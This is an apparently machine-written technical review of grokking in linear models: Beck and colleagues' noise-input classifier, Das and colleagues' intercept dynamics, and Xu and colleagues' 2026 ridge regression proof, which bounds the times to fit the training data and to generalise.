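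Under the exponential loss, the two kinds of weight separate neatly:

training loss = e^(−b) × the average of e^(−S·z) over the training examples.

The factor e^(−b) changes how fast the noise weights move but not their path. Below the threshold, every choice of S gives some training example a negative S·z, so the average has a minimum at a finite S and the noise weights settle there. The weight b keeps growing like ln t, and accuracy on new examples approaches 100 per cent.

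Above the threshold, the noise weights grow forever in proportion to b. Accuracy then approaches Φ(1/(σM)), where M is the margin that the noise inputs can achieve alone, so the classifier never generalises perfectly. Below the threshold, the weight on the useful input outgrows the noise weights. Training does not remove the noise weights in either case, whereas weight decay does remove them in the two-weight example.

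### Why the delay grows near the threshold

Just below r = 1/2, the noise inputs can almost separate the training examples, so the noise weights settle at large values. When σ is large, they reach those values quickly. The classifier then fits its training data mostly through chance patterns in the noise and does little better than guessing on new examples until b has grown large enough to outweigh the noise. A long delay before the classifier generalizes therefore needs both a large σ and an r close to 1/2.

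Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one noise input and two training examples, with noise values of 1 and −(1 − 2r). Here r only sets how close the examples are to being separable and no longer counts anything. The noise weight settles at ln(1/(1 − 2r))/(2(1 − r)). To derive the delay, they assume σ is large enough for the noise weight to be at this value from the start. The times below use the same assumption, with b starting at zero, a learning rate of 0.01 and new noise values drawn from a standard normal distribution.

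| r | Settled noise weight | Steps until both training examples are right | Steps until accuracy on new examples is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | about 40 | about 1,000 |
| 0.49 | 3.8 | about 15 | about 100,000 |
| 0.499 | 6.2 | about 3 | about 5.3 million |

The delay is even longer when measured by the loss. Beck and colleagues find that the loss on new examples takes roughly exp(½ ln²(1 − 2r)) times as long as the training loss to reach the same very small value. This factor is about 2,100 at r = 0.49 and 240 million at r = 0.499. The loss improves more slowly than accuracy because most of it comes from the rare new examples on which the noise is most misleading.

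In the full model, trained on 40,000 examples with σ = 5, the delay was substantial only when r approached 1/2 from below. The test loss rose and then fell, as in the original division experiment. Measuring accuracy requires no adjustable tolerance here, because each answer is either right or wrong.

With plain gradient descent, accuracy on new examples rose from the start of training, whereas in the division experiment it stayed low for a long time. Beck and colleagues switched to Adam to get closer to that pattern, using 4,000 examples, r = 0.495 and σ = 1. Accuracy then stayed at 50 per cent early in training before rising. But a dataset of this size has about a 26 per cent chance, by the coin-toss formula, of being separable by its noise, in which case the classifier would never generalise perfectly. Pronounced grokking in this model therefore requires quite particular data.

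Perfect generalisation also requires the useful input to be nearly free of noise. At r = 0.4, noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of μ made little difference. At 25 or 50 per cent, final accuracy was below 100 per cent, and the test loss eventually grew without limit.

Beck and colleagues prove the threshold and the two final outcomes in the limit of small steps, using the exponential loss to describe late training. Their proof that the noise weights become large near the threshold is less complete. It gives a lower bound divided by the largest distance between two training examples, which grows with the input dimension, so in high dimensions the experiments are better evidence than the bound. Beck and colleagues derive the length of the delay only for the two-example model. They also conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points, where two solutions exchange stability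 and training becomes slow.

### An intercept that should be zero

The delay that Das and colleagues studied comes from an intercept that the classifier doesn't need. In their theory, the maximum-margin boundary passes through the origin, so the best intercept is zero, but gradient descent can still change it. Under the exponential loss, the intercept changes at a rate proportional to

A⁺e^(−b) − A⁻e^b,

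where A⁺ is the sum of e^(−w·x) over the positive training examples and A⁻ is the sum of e^(w·x) over the negative ones. The two terms balance when b = ½ ln(A⁺/A⁻), so training moves the intercept towards this value. Because the balance point changes as the weights grow, they divide training into three phases.

1. At first, all the training examples influence the intercept. It stays near zero if the classes are the same size, but if one class is larger, the intercept shifts the boundary away from that class.
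2. Later, only the support vectors matter. If one class has more of them, the intercept moves towards a new value, and the boundary moves away from the origin even if the classes are balanced. Accuracy near the boundary gets worse.
3. The intercept settles while the weights keep growing. The distance of the boundary from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, so the boundary moves back towards its ideal position.

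In one run with two inputs, the second phase began after about 5,000 steps and the third after about 50,000. The third lasted for the rest of the 10 million steps.

The third phase can be extremely slow. If the intercept has settled and the weights grow in proportion to ln t, the boundary's offset shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. The offset then halves between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, because ln 1,000,000 is twice ln 1,000, and halves again by step 10¹². *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) raises the question of whether variable step sizes could speed up the approach to the maximum-margin boundary.

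The first version of the proof assumed that after a certain time the residual ρ(t) had reached its limit exactly and only support vectors mattered. A later revision instead bounds the residual's distance from its limit by a constant times t^(−p), provided the support vectors span the data. Here p is the smallest of 1, θ − 1 and an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the support vectors, where θ is the lowest score ŵ gives any example that is not a support vector. In the experiments θ was about 1.26, so halving this bound takes at least 15 times as many steps.

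The revision also proves that the intercept converges to ½ ln(Ã⁺/Ã⁻), where the two sums now cover only the support vectors and use the limit of the residual in place of w. If the support vectors in the two classes have similar influence, this value is about half the logarithm of the ratio of the numbers of support vectors in the two classes.

To test this, Das and colleagues placed 700 of the 2,000 training examples exactly on the margin and varied how many belonged to each class, while keeping the classes equal in size overall. For splits of 350 to 350, 367 to 333, 382 to 318 and 400 to 300, the predicted limits were 0, 0.049, 0.092 and 0.144. More uneven splits led to a larger intercept, a boundary that shifted further and slower improvement on test examples near it. Because only the split changed, this is good evidence that support vectors control the intercept, although every run used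 the same random seed.

They also looked for the predicted movement of the intercept in a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. They first removed about 190 of the nearly 11,800 training images to make the rest linearly separable. Among the remaining images, the larger class had fewer support vectors, so the theory predicts that the intercept is pulled in opposite directions early and late in training. However, they identified the support vectors from the pixels, while the output intercept depends on the features in the hidden layer. The test images also followed the ordinary distribution, so the experiment checked the intercept but did not test delayed generalisation near the boundary.

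### The delay depends on the test data

Das and colleagues did not observe grokking when test data followed the training distribution. They observed it when every test example lay within a narrow band beside the ideal boundary, and when they altered test examples to mislead the classifier. Both are distribution shifts, whereas Beck and colleagues' classifier generalises late on test data that follows the training distribution.

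The size of the band explains much of the difference. The two-input examples come from a square with sides of length 10, and the concentrated test examples lie between 0.0005 and 0.01 from the ideal boundary. A boundary parallel to the ideal one but shifted by 0.005 misclassifies about 6 in 10,000 ordinary examples and 24 per cent of the concentrated ones.

In the first version of the paper, the concentrated test set takes 17,500 times as long as the training set to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 4 times for the ordinary test set. But the ratios use different training times, 400 steps for the concentrated set and 500,000 for the ordinary one, although the choice of test set cannot affect training. If both used 500,000 steps, the ratio for the concentrated set would be 14, well below the 100 that Das and colleagues require for grokking. The delay is clearer at a threshold of 99.9 per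 cent, which accuracy reached within 10 steps on the training set and after about a million on the concentrated set.

The runs with planted support vectors are weaker evidence of a delay. Every support vector lies 0.0005 from the ideal boundary, and every test example lies farther away. If the learned boundary is already parallel to the ideal one, as the theory assumes for late training, any shift that misclassifies a test example also misclassifies every support vector of that class, which is at least 300 of the 2,000 training examples. Training accuracy is then at most 85 per cent while test accuracy is imperfect, so the classifier cannot fit its training data first and generalise later.

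The theory also doesn't predict how long the delay lasts. In the first version, the estimated time to reach a test accuracy of 1 − ε is exp(|b∞|/(1 + 2ε(2α − 1))), where b∞ is the limit of the intercept and α = 10 sets the width of the band. For the most uneven split, this is at most e^0.144, or about one step. The revision has a lower bound instead, which also cannot exceed e^0.144.

The 1/ln t description applies to a much later stage of training than the experiments reached. Support vectors 0.0005 from the boundary get a score of 1 only when the weight vector is about 2,000 long. A rough calculation for the planted data gives a length of about 50 after 10 million steps, so logarithmic growth has not yet begun.

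### Whether implicit bias counts as complexity

The classifier of Beck and colleagues shows that grokking need not be "guided by complexity", if that means the objective contains a complexity penalty. Levi's linear student had already generalised late without a penalty, but this classifier also has a rival solution. It first fits its training data using the noise and later comes to rely on the useful input.

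A defender of the complexity route could also count implicit bias as guidance. The maximum-margin boundary is arguably simple, because it has the shortest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Soudry and colleagues also cite a result by Rosset and co-authors that minimising the logistic loss with ever weaker weight decay leads to the same boundary. Below r = 1/2, this boundary uses only the useful input, so gradient descent ends up at a simple solution that generalises.

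This defence requires a different measure of complexity. The sum of squared weights, which Miller and colleagues used in their linear experiment, grows without limit as the classifier generalises. The length of the weights relative to the lowest training score would be a better choice, but it isn't always lowest for the true rule. Suppose the noise inputs alone can separate the training examples with a margin of 1. The maximum-margin boundary then needs weights of length 0.71 to give every training example a score of at least 1, while the true rule needs a length of 1. With σ = 1, this boundary, though simpler by that measure, classifies only 84 per cent of new examples correctly.

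Counting implicit bias as a complexity penalty also makes the complexity account much broader. Gradient descent favours large margins on every linearly separable dataset, including those where the classifier generalises promptly, so this bias alone cannot predict grokking. Beck and colleagues base their model's predictions on the dimension ratio and the strength of the noise. A defender of the complexity account could choose the margin as the measure in advance and test whether it improves between fitting and generalising. The work of Das and colleagues suggests that it need not improve steadily, because in the second of their three phases the boundary moves away from the maximum-margin position.

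## A proof for ridge regression, 2026

A linear classifier trained on separable data approaches the same boundary wherever it starts. But when linear regression has more weights than training examples and no penalty, gradient descent stops at the exact fit nearest its starting point, so a bad start can leave a bad model. Weight decay can correct the model, but only slowly. Xu and colleagues used this to prove that ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, can grok under their strict definition. They posted the proof in January 2026 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML that summer.

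### Two weights that both start at 1

A variant of the earlier two-weight example contains most of the proof. Suppose the right answer is always 0, both weights start at 1, and the only training input is (1, 0). The squared training error is then w₁². If the two components of a new input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on it is w₁² + w₂².

With half the squared error as the loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.001, each step multiplies w₁ by 0.8999 and w₂ by 0.9999. The training error falls below 0.01 after 22 steps, and the expected test error after about 23,000. With λ = 0, w₂ stays at 1 and the test error never falls below 1.

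The same split exists with n examples and m features when m is larger than n. Let θ be the student's list of weights. One part of θ is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, and it alone determines the predictions on the training data. The other part is perpendicular to all of those vectors and lies in the unseen directions, of which there are at least m − n. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the unseen part by

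1 − ηλ,

whatever the training data contain. In the seen directions, the student's distance from its final weights shrinks at least as fast as

1 − η(μ + λ)

per step, where μ measures how much the training examples vary along the seen direction that they cover least. When λ is much smaller than μ, the data set the pace in the seen directions, while weight decay alone sets it in the unseen ones.

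### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers any fixed features and any "realisable" target, which is Xu and colleagues' term for an exact weighted sum of those features. The weights in that sum are the "teacher" weights θ*. The student's initial weights θ₀ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ν². Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error, half the mean squared error, is at least ε. Let t₂ be the first step at which the expected squared error on new data is at most c, where c is at least ε. The theorem guarantees three things with probability at least 1 − δ.

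1. The student fits its training data early: t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ημ).
2. It generalises badly until much later: t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/s) + ‖θ*‖)²) ] / (4ηλ).
3. Its error on new data eventually stays at or below ε.

Here b is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, and s is the mean squared size of the features along the direction in which they are smallest. The bound on t₁ does not contain λ, while the bound on t₂ is proportional to 1/λ. Shrinking λ can therefore make the grokking gap arbitrarily long.

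The theorem needs enough data, enough features and weak enough decay:

- The number of examples n must be at least of order b⁴‖θ*‖⁴ ln(1/δ)/ε².
- The number of features must exceed n by at least the order of the largest of ln(1/δ), ‖θ*‖²/ν² and c²/(s²ν²).
- The decay λ must be at most of the order of the smaller of ε/‖θ*‖² and b√ε/‖θ*‖.

The condition on features ensures that the student's initial weights in the unseen directions are large compared with the teacher's weights, so its predictions on new data start out bad. The condition on λ keeps the penalty from spoiling the fit to the training data. The sample size matters only for the third guarantee.

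The main statement of the theorem differs from the proof in two places. In the condition on features, the main statement squares c and s, but the proof needs only c/(sν²). The main statement also allows learning rates up to 1/(λ + μ), which can be too high for the directions in which the examples vary most. At the default settings of the experiments, this limit permits a learning rate of 200, at which training diverges. The appendix uses the safe limit 1/(λ + b²). Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion.

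### Why the final weights generalise

The third guarantee follows from a bound on the size of the weights. Gradient descent ends at the minimum of the training error plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². The teacher's weights θ* have zero training error, so the objective at θ* is (λ/2)‖θ*‖², and the minimum cannot be higher. The student's final weights therefore have a norm no larger than the teacher's, and its training error is at most (λ/2)‖θ*‖². A standard result in learning theory then implies that, given enough examples, every linear model with weights this small does about as well on new data as on the training data.

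Miller and colleagues assume this step in their complexity account, but the ridge regression proof derives it from a specific measure of complexity, the sum of squared weights, and a stated amount of data. Boursier and colleagues had proved that the norm falls slowly after the model fits its data, but not that the first solution generalises badly or that the last one generalises well.

A proof of grokking must also give a lower limit on the time a model takes to generalise. The theorem by Tikeng Notsawo and co-authors for other penalties gives only an upper limit. An earlier paper by Z. Xu and co-authors (2024) came closer, for a neural network that classifies clustered data. After one training step, the network fits its training data but does no better than chance on new data, and it later generalises perfectly. Z. Xu and co-authors did not prove that its performance on new data is still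 at chance after the second step. Xu and colleagues say their own bounds on the delay are, to their knowledge, the first rigorous ones that depend on the training settings.

### A hundred examples and a thousand features

In the default experiment, the student has 1,000 features and 100 training examples, so the dimension ratio r is 10. The features are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/1,000. The teacher's weight vector has length 1, and each of the student's initial weights has variance 1. The learning rate is 1, λ is 0.0001, and both error thresholds are 0.01.

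For features of this kind, Xu and colleagues derive more explicit bounds:

t₁ ≤ ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ημ) and t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν²/(8mε)] / (2.02ηλ).

The Marchenko–Pastur distribution gives a μ of about 0.0047, so the student should fit its training data within about 1,500 steps and take at least 12,000 steps to generalise.

These bounds are conservative. Tracking the weights separately in each direction gives a t₁ of about 210 steps and a t₂ of about 23,000, so the student takes roughly a hundred times as long to generalise as to fit. The table gives the bounds and the tracked times for the default settings and for changes to one setting at a time.

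| Setting | t₁ at most | t₁ calculated | t₂ at least | t₂ calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,500 | 210 | 12,000 | 23,000 |
| λ = 0.00001 | 1,500 | 210 | 120,000 | 230,000 |
| 50 examples | 590 | 100 | 12,200 | 23,300 |
| 200 examples | 4,600 | 450 | 11,400 | 22,300 |
| 10,000 features | 1,000 | 200 | 12,500 | 23,000 |
| Initial variance 10 | 1,800 | 370 | 23,400 | 34,500 |

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues found the same dependence on each setting. Weaker decay delayed generalisation in proportion to 1/λ but did not change the fitting time. Larger initial weights delayed both fitting and generalisation, each in proportion to the logarithm of ν². The unseen directions shrink much more slowly, so the same increase in ν² adds far more steps to t₂ than to t₁ and widens the gap between them.

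The number of training examples affects this delay less than in the original experiments. Power and colleagues found that a network took much longer to generalise when it had fewer examples. In ridge regression with many more features than examples, reducing the number of examples hardly changes when the student generalises. The delay grows a little, partly because the student fits a smaller training set sooner and partly because weight decay has more unseen directions to shrink.

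Adding features has little effect on the delay either, whereas in Miller and colleagues' networks, adding useless inputs to arithmetic tasks lengthened it roughly exponentially. The two experiments differ slightly because each feature's variance here falls as the number of features rises. But even with a fixed variance, the delay would grow only logarithmically with the number of features.

### A delay in the loss itself

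When the linear student of Levi and colleagues reached high training accuracy at a dimension ratio of 0.9, only about 2 per cent of its generalisation error was left. In the default ridge experiment, about 86 per cent of the test error remains when the training error falls to 0.01. Errors in the unseen directions do not contribute to the training error, so the test error can stay large however small the training error becomes. Ridge regression can therefore meet the strict definition, which Levi's student could not.

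The shape of the late improvement still depends on how it is measured and plotted. The test error falls by a constant fraction per step, and it looks flat for a long time mainly because researchers plot training time on a logarithmic scale. Xu and colleagues also counted an answer as correct when its squared error was below 0.01, and with this measure they saw the plateau familiar from classification. So the plateau can be an artefact of the measure, as Levi and colleagues argued for their own model, even when the delay is real.

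### Starting at zero

Xu and colleagues remark that gradient descent could have directly reached the solution that the student finally approaches. If all the weights start at zero, each update is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so the weight vector never gains a component in an unseen direction. The student then converges directly to the exact fit with the smallest norm, even without weight decay. In the earlier two-weight example, where the true rule was x₁ and w₂ started at 3, starting at (0, 0) would have led directly to the correct weights (1, 0).

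They describe the random start as a misspecified prior, meaning a bad initial guess about the weights. The training data can correct that guess only in the seen directions. In the other directions, the guess remains until weight decay replaces it with a better one, that the weights are small. The delay therefore shows only that the student started far from a simple solution and that weight decay was weak, not that a simple solution is hard to find.

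The default experiment shows this especially clearly. The squared length of the student's initial weights is about 1,000 times that of the teacher's. The teacher's answers are so small that a model with all its weights at zero has an expected squared error of only 0.001 on new data, a tenth of the threshold. A student that started at zero would therefore count as having generalised before any training.

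The fully trained student is barely better than the all-zero model, because with 100 examples it can learn the teacher's weights in only 100 of the 1,000 directions. This lowers the error from 0.001 to about 0.0009. Almost all of the late improvement therefore comes from losing the initial weights, not from learning the teacher's rule. The explicit bound on t₂ even assumes that the all-zero model meets the threshold.

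The experiment also uses only 100 examples, while the theorem, with the constants in its proof, would require more than 60 million for an error of 0.01. The experiment can still test the delay, because the first two guarantees do not need so much data. But the small size of the teacher's answers, rather than the theorem, explains why this student eventually generalises.

When the features have the same size in every direction, the conditions of the full theorem imply that the all-zero model has an error below ε. There must be more features than examples, and because the features' total length is limited, having so many makes the teacher's outputs very small. The theorem is more informative when the features are uneven. If they are large along the teacher's direction and small along most others, the all-zero model can be badly wrong, and the student has to learn the teacher's rule from the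 data as well as lose its initial weights.

In *Omnigrok*, the delay is the logarithm of the ratio of the starting norm to the target norm, divided by λ, and the bound on t₂ has nearly the same form. In ridge regression, the relevant starting norm is the length of the weights in the unseen directions. The theorem rigorously supports the weight-norm explanation in a model without hidden layers. It does not require a spherical zone in which every model generalises, because the data determine the weights in the seen directions.

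### Two earlier linear cases

Miller and colleagues' linear experiment has the same structure, although neither paper makes the comparison. It has four weights but only two training examples, which leaves two unseen directions where only the penalty acts. The model can also represent the target exactly. The squared initial weights sum to 2.43, which is 27 times the teacher's 0.09.

The theorem does not apply to this small case, because its probabilistic guarantees are vacuous with two examples and two unseen directions, and features such as x³ are unbounded when x is normally distributed. But the step that causes the delay does not depend on probability. Each update multiplies the unseen part of the weights by a constant factor, even if it uses only one of the two examples.

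Starting at zero would remove the delay here too. In the worked example with training inputs 1 and −1, gradient descent without a penalty would move the weights in a straight line from zero towards 0.13, 0, 0.13 and −0.07. The predictions would have their final signs after the first step, so the model would from then on classify both training examples and about 88 per cent of new inputs correctly.

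Xu and colleagues list the absence of weight decay in Levi and colleagues' work as one difference from their own. This is wrong, because the 2023 paper has a section on weight decay and gives equations for both losses at any dimension ratio. Levi and colleagues also state that one over the weight decay coefficient sets the timescale of the generalisation loss when there are more input dimensions than examples. The 2026 theorem gives the same scaling, so its new contributions are the proof, the explicit bounds and the more general features.

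The two papers' results are compatible because the theorem's condition on sample size rules out Levi's case. Levi's student never generalises perfectly when r is above 1 and the teacher is random, while the theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small error with more features than examples. In Levi's setup, the squared length of a typical input equals the number of dimensions d, and the teacher's squared length is one half. The condition would therefore require the number of examples to grow in proportion to d², which is impossible if there are fewer examples than dimensions.

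### Networks with fixed and trained features

Xu and colleagues tested the same settings on a network with random, fixed hidden weights. Training changed only the output weights, so this was still linear regression, on 10,000 features. The target was a single hidden unit with its own weights. The network's features could approximate it closely but not reproduce it exactly. Weaker decay again delayed generalisation, and fewer examples again led to a faster fit. The network's width made little difference.

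Increasing the initial scale did not noticeably lengthen the delay in this test, but it increased the difference between the two errors while the student was overfitting. The scale applied to the fixed hidden weights, and therefore to the features, whereas in the ridge experiment it applied to the trained weights. Another set of random features, made from cosines, also led to late generalisation, but only after careful tuning.

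They then trained both layers of a network with 1,000 hidden units on 50 examples. The fitting and generalising times depended on the settings much as they did in ridge regression. The paper's abstract states that the quantitative bounds also capture the behaviour of non-linear networks, but the experiment supports only a qualitative match.

This last test is seriously limited because its target was the zero function, which a network can learn by shrinking its weights, without any features. The result shows that weight decay can slowly remove large initial weights from a network as well, but not that modular addition groks for this reason. A network of this kind also cannot avoid the delay by starting with every weight at zero, because the gradients in both layers would then be zero and training would never begin.

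### Noisy labels and learned features

The proof depends on the target being realisable. This guarantees that some short list of weights fits every training answer exactly, so under weak decay, fitting the data never conflicts with finding the rule. If the answers contain noise, an exact fit reproduces the noise. Ridge regression approaches such a fit as λ approaches zero, so the weak decay needed for a long delay may also prevent the student from ever generalising.

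Xu and colleagues report that their methods do not identify settings that guarantee grokking when the target is not realisable. In experiments with 5,000 features, 100 examples and noise added to the training answers, the student still generalised late, and the amount of noise made little difference to the timing. A proof for noisy answers would need to show that λ can be both small enough to cause a long delay and large enough to keep the noise from spoiling the result.

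They also tried to prove that a network can grok by moving from lazy to rich training. Even when the target was zero and only the hidden layer was trained, they could not prove that the network stays in the overfitting stage. Each hidden unit stays close to its initial weights in lazy training, but many small changes can add up and might bring the network's output close to zero on new inputs early in training. In ridge regression, the unseen weights cannot change in this way, because the features are fixed and the training error does not affect those weights.
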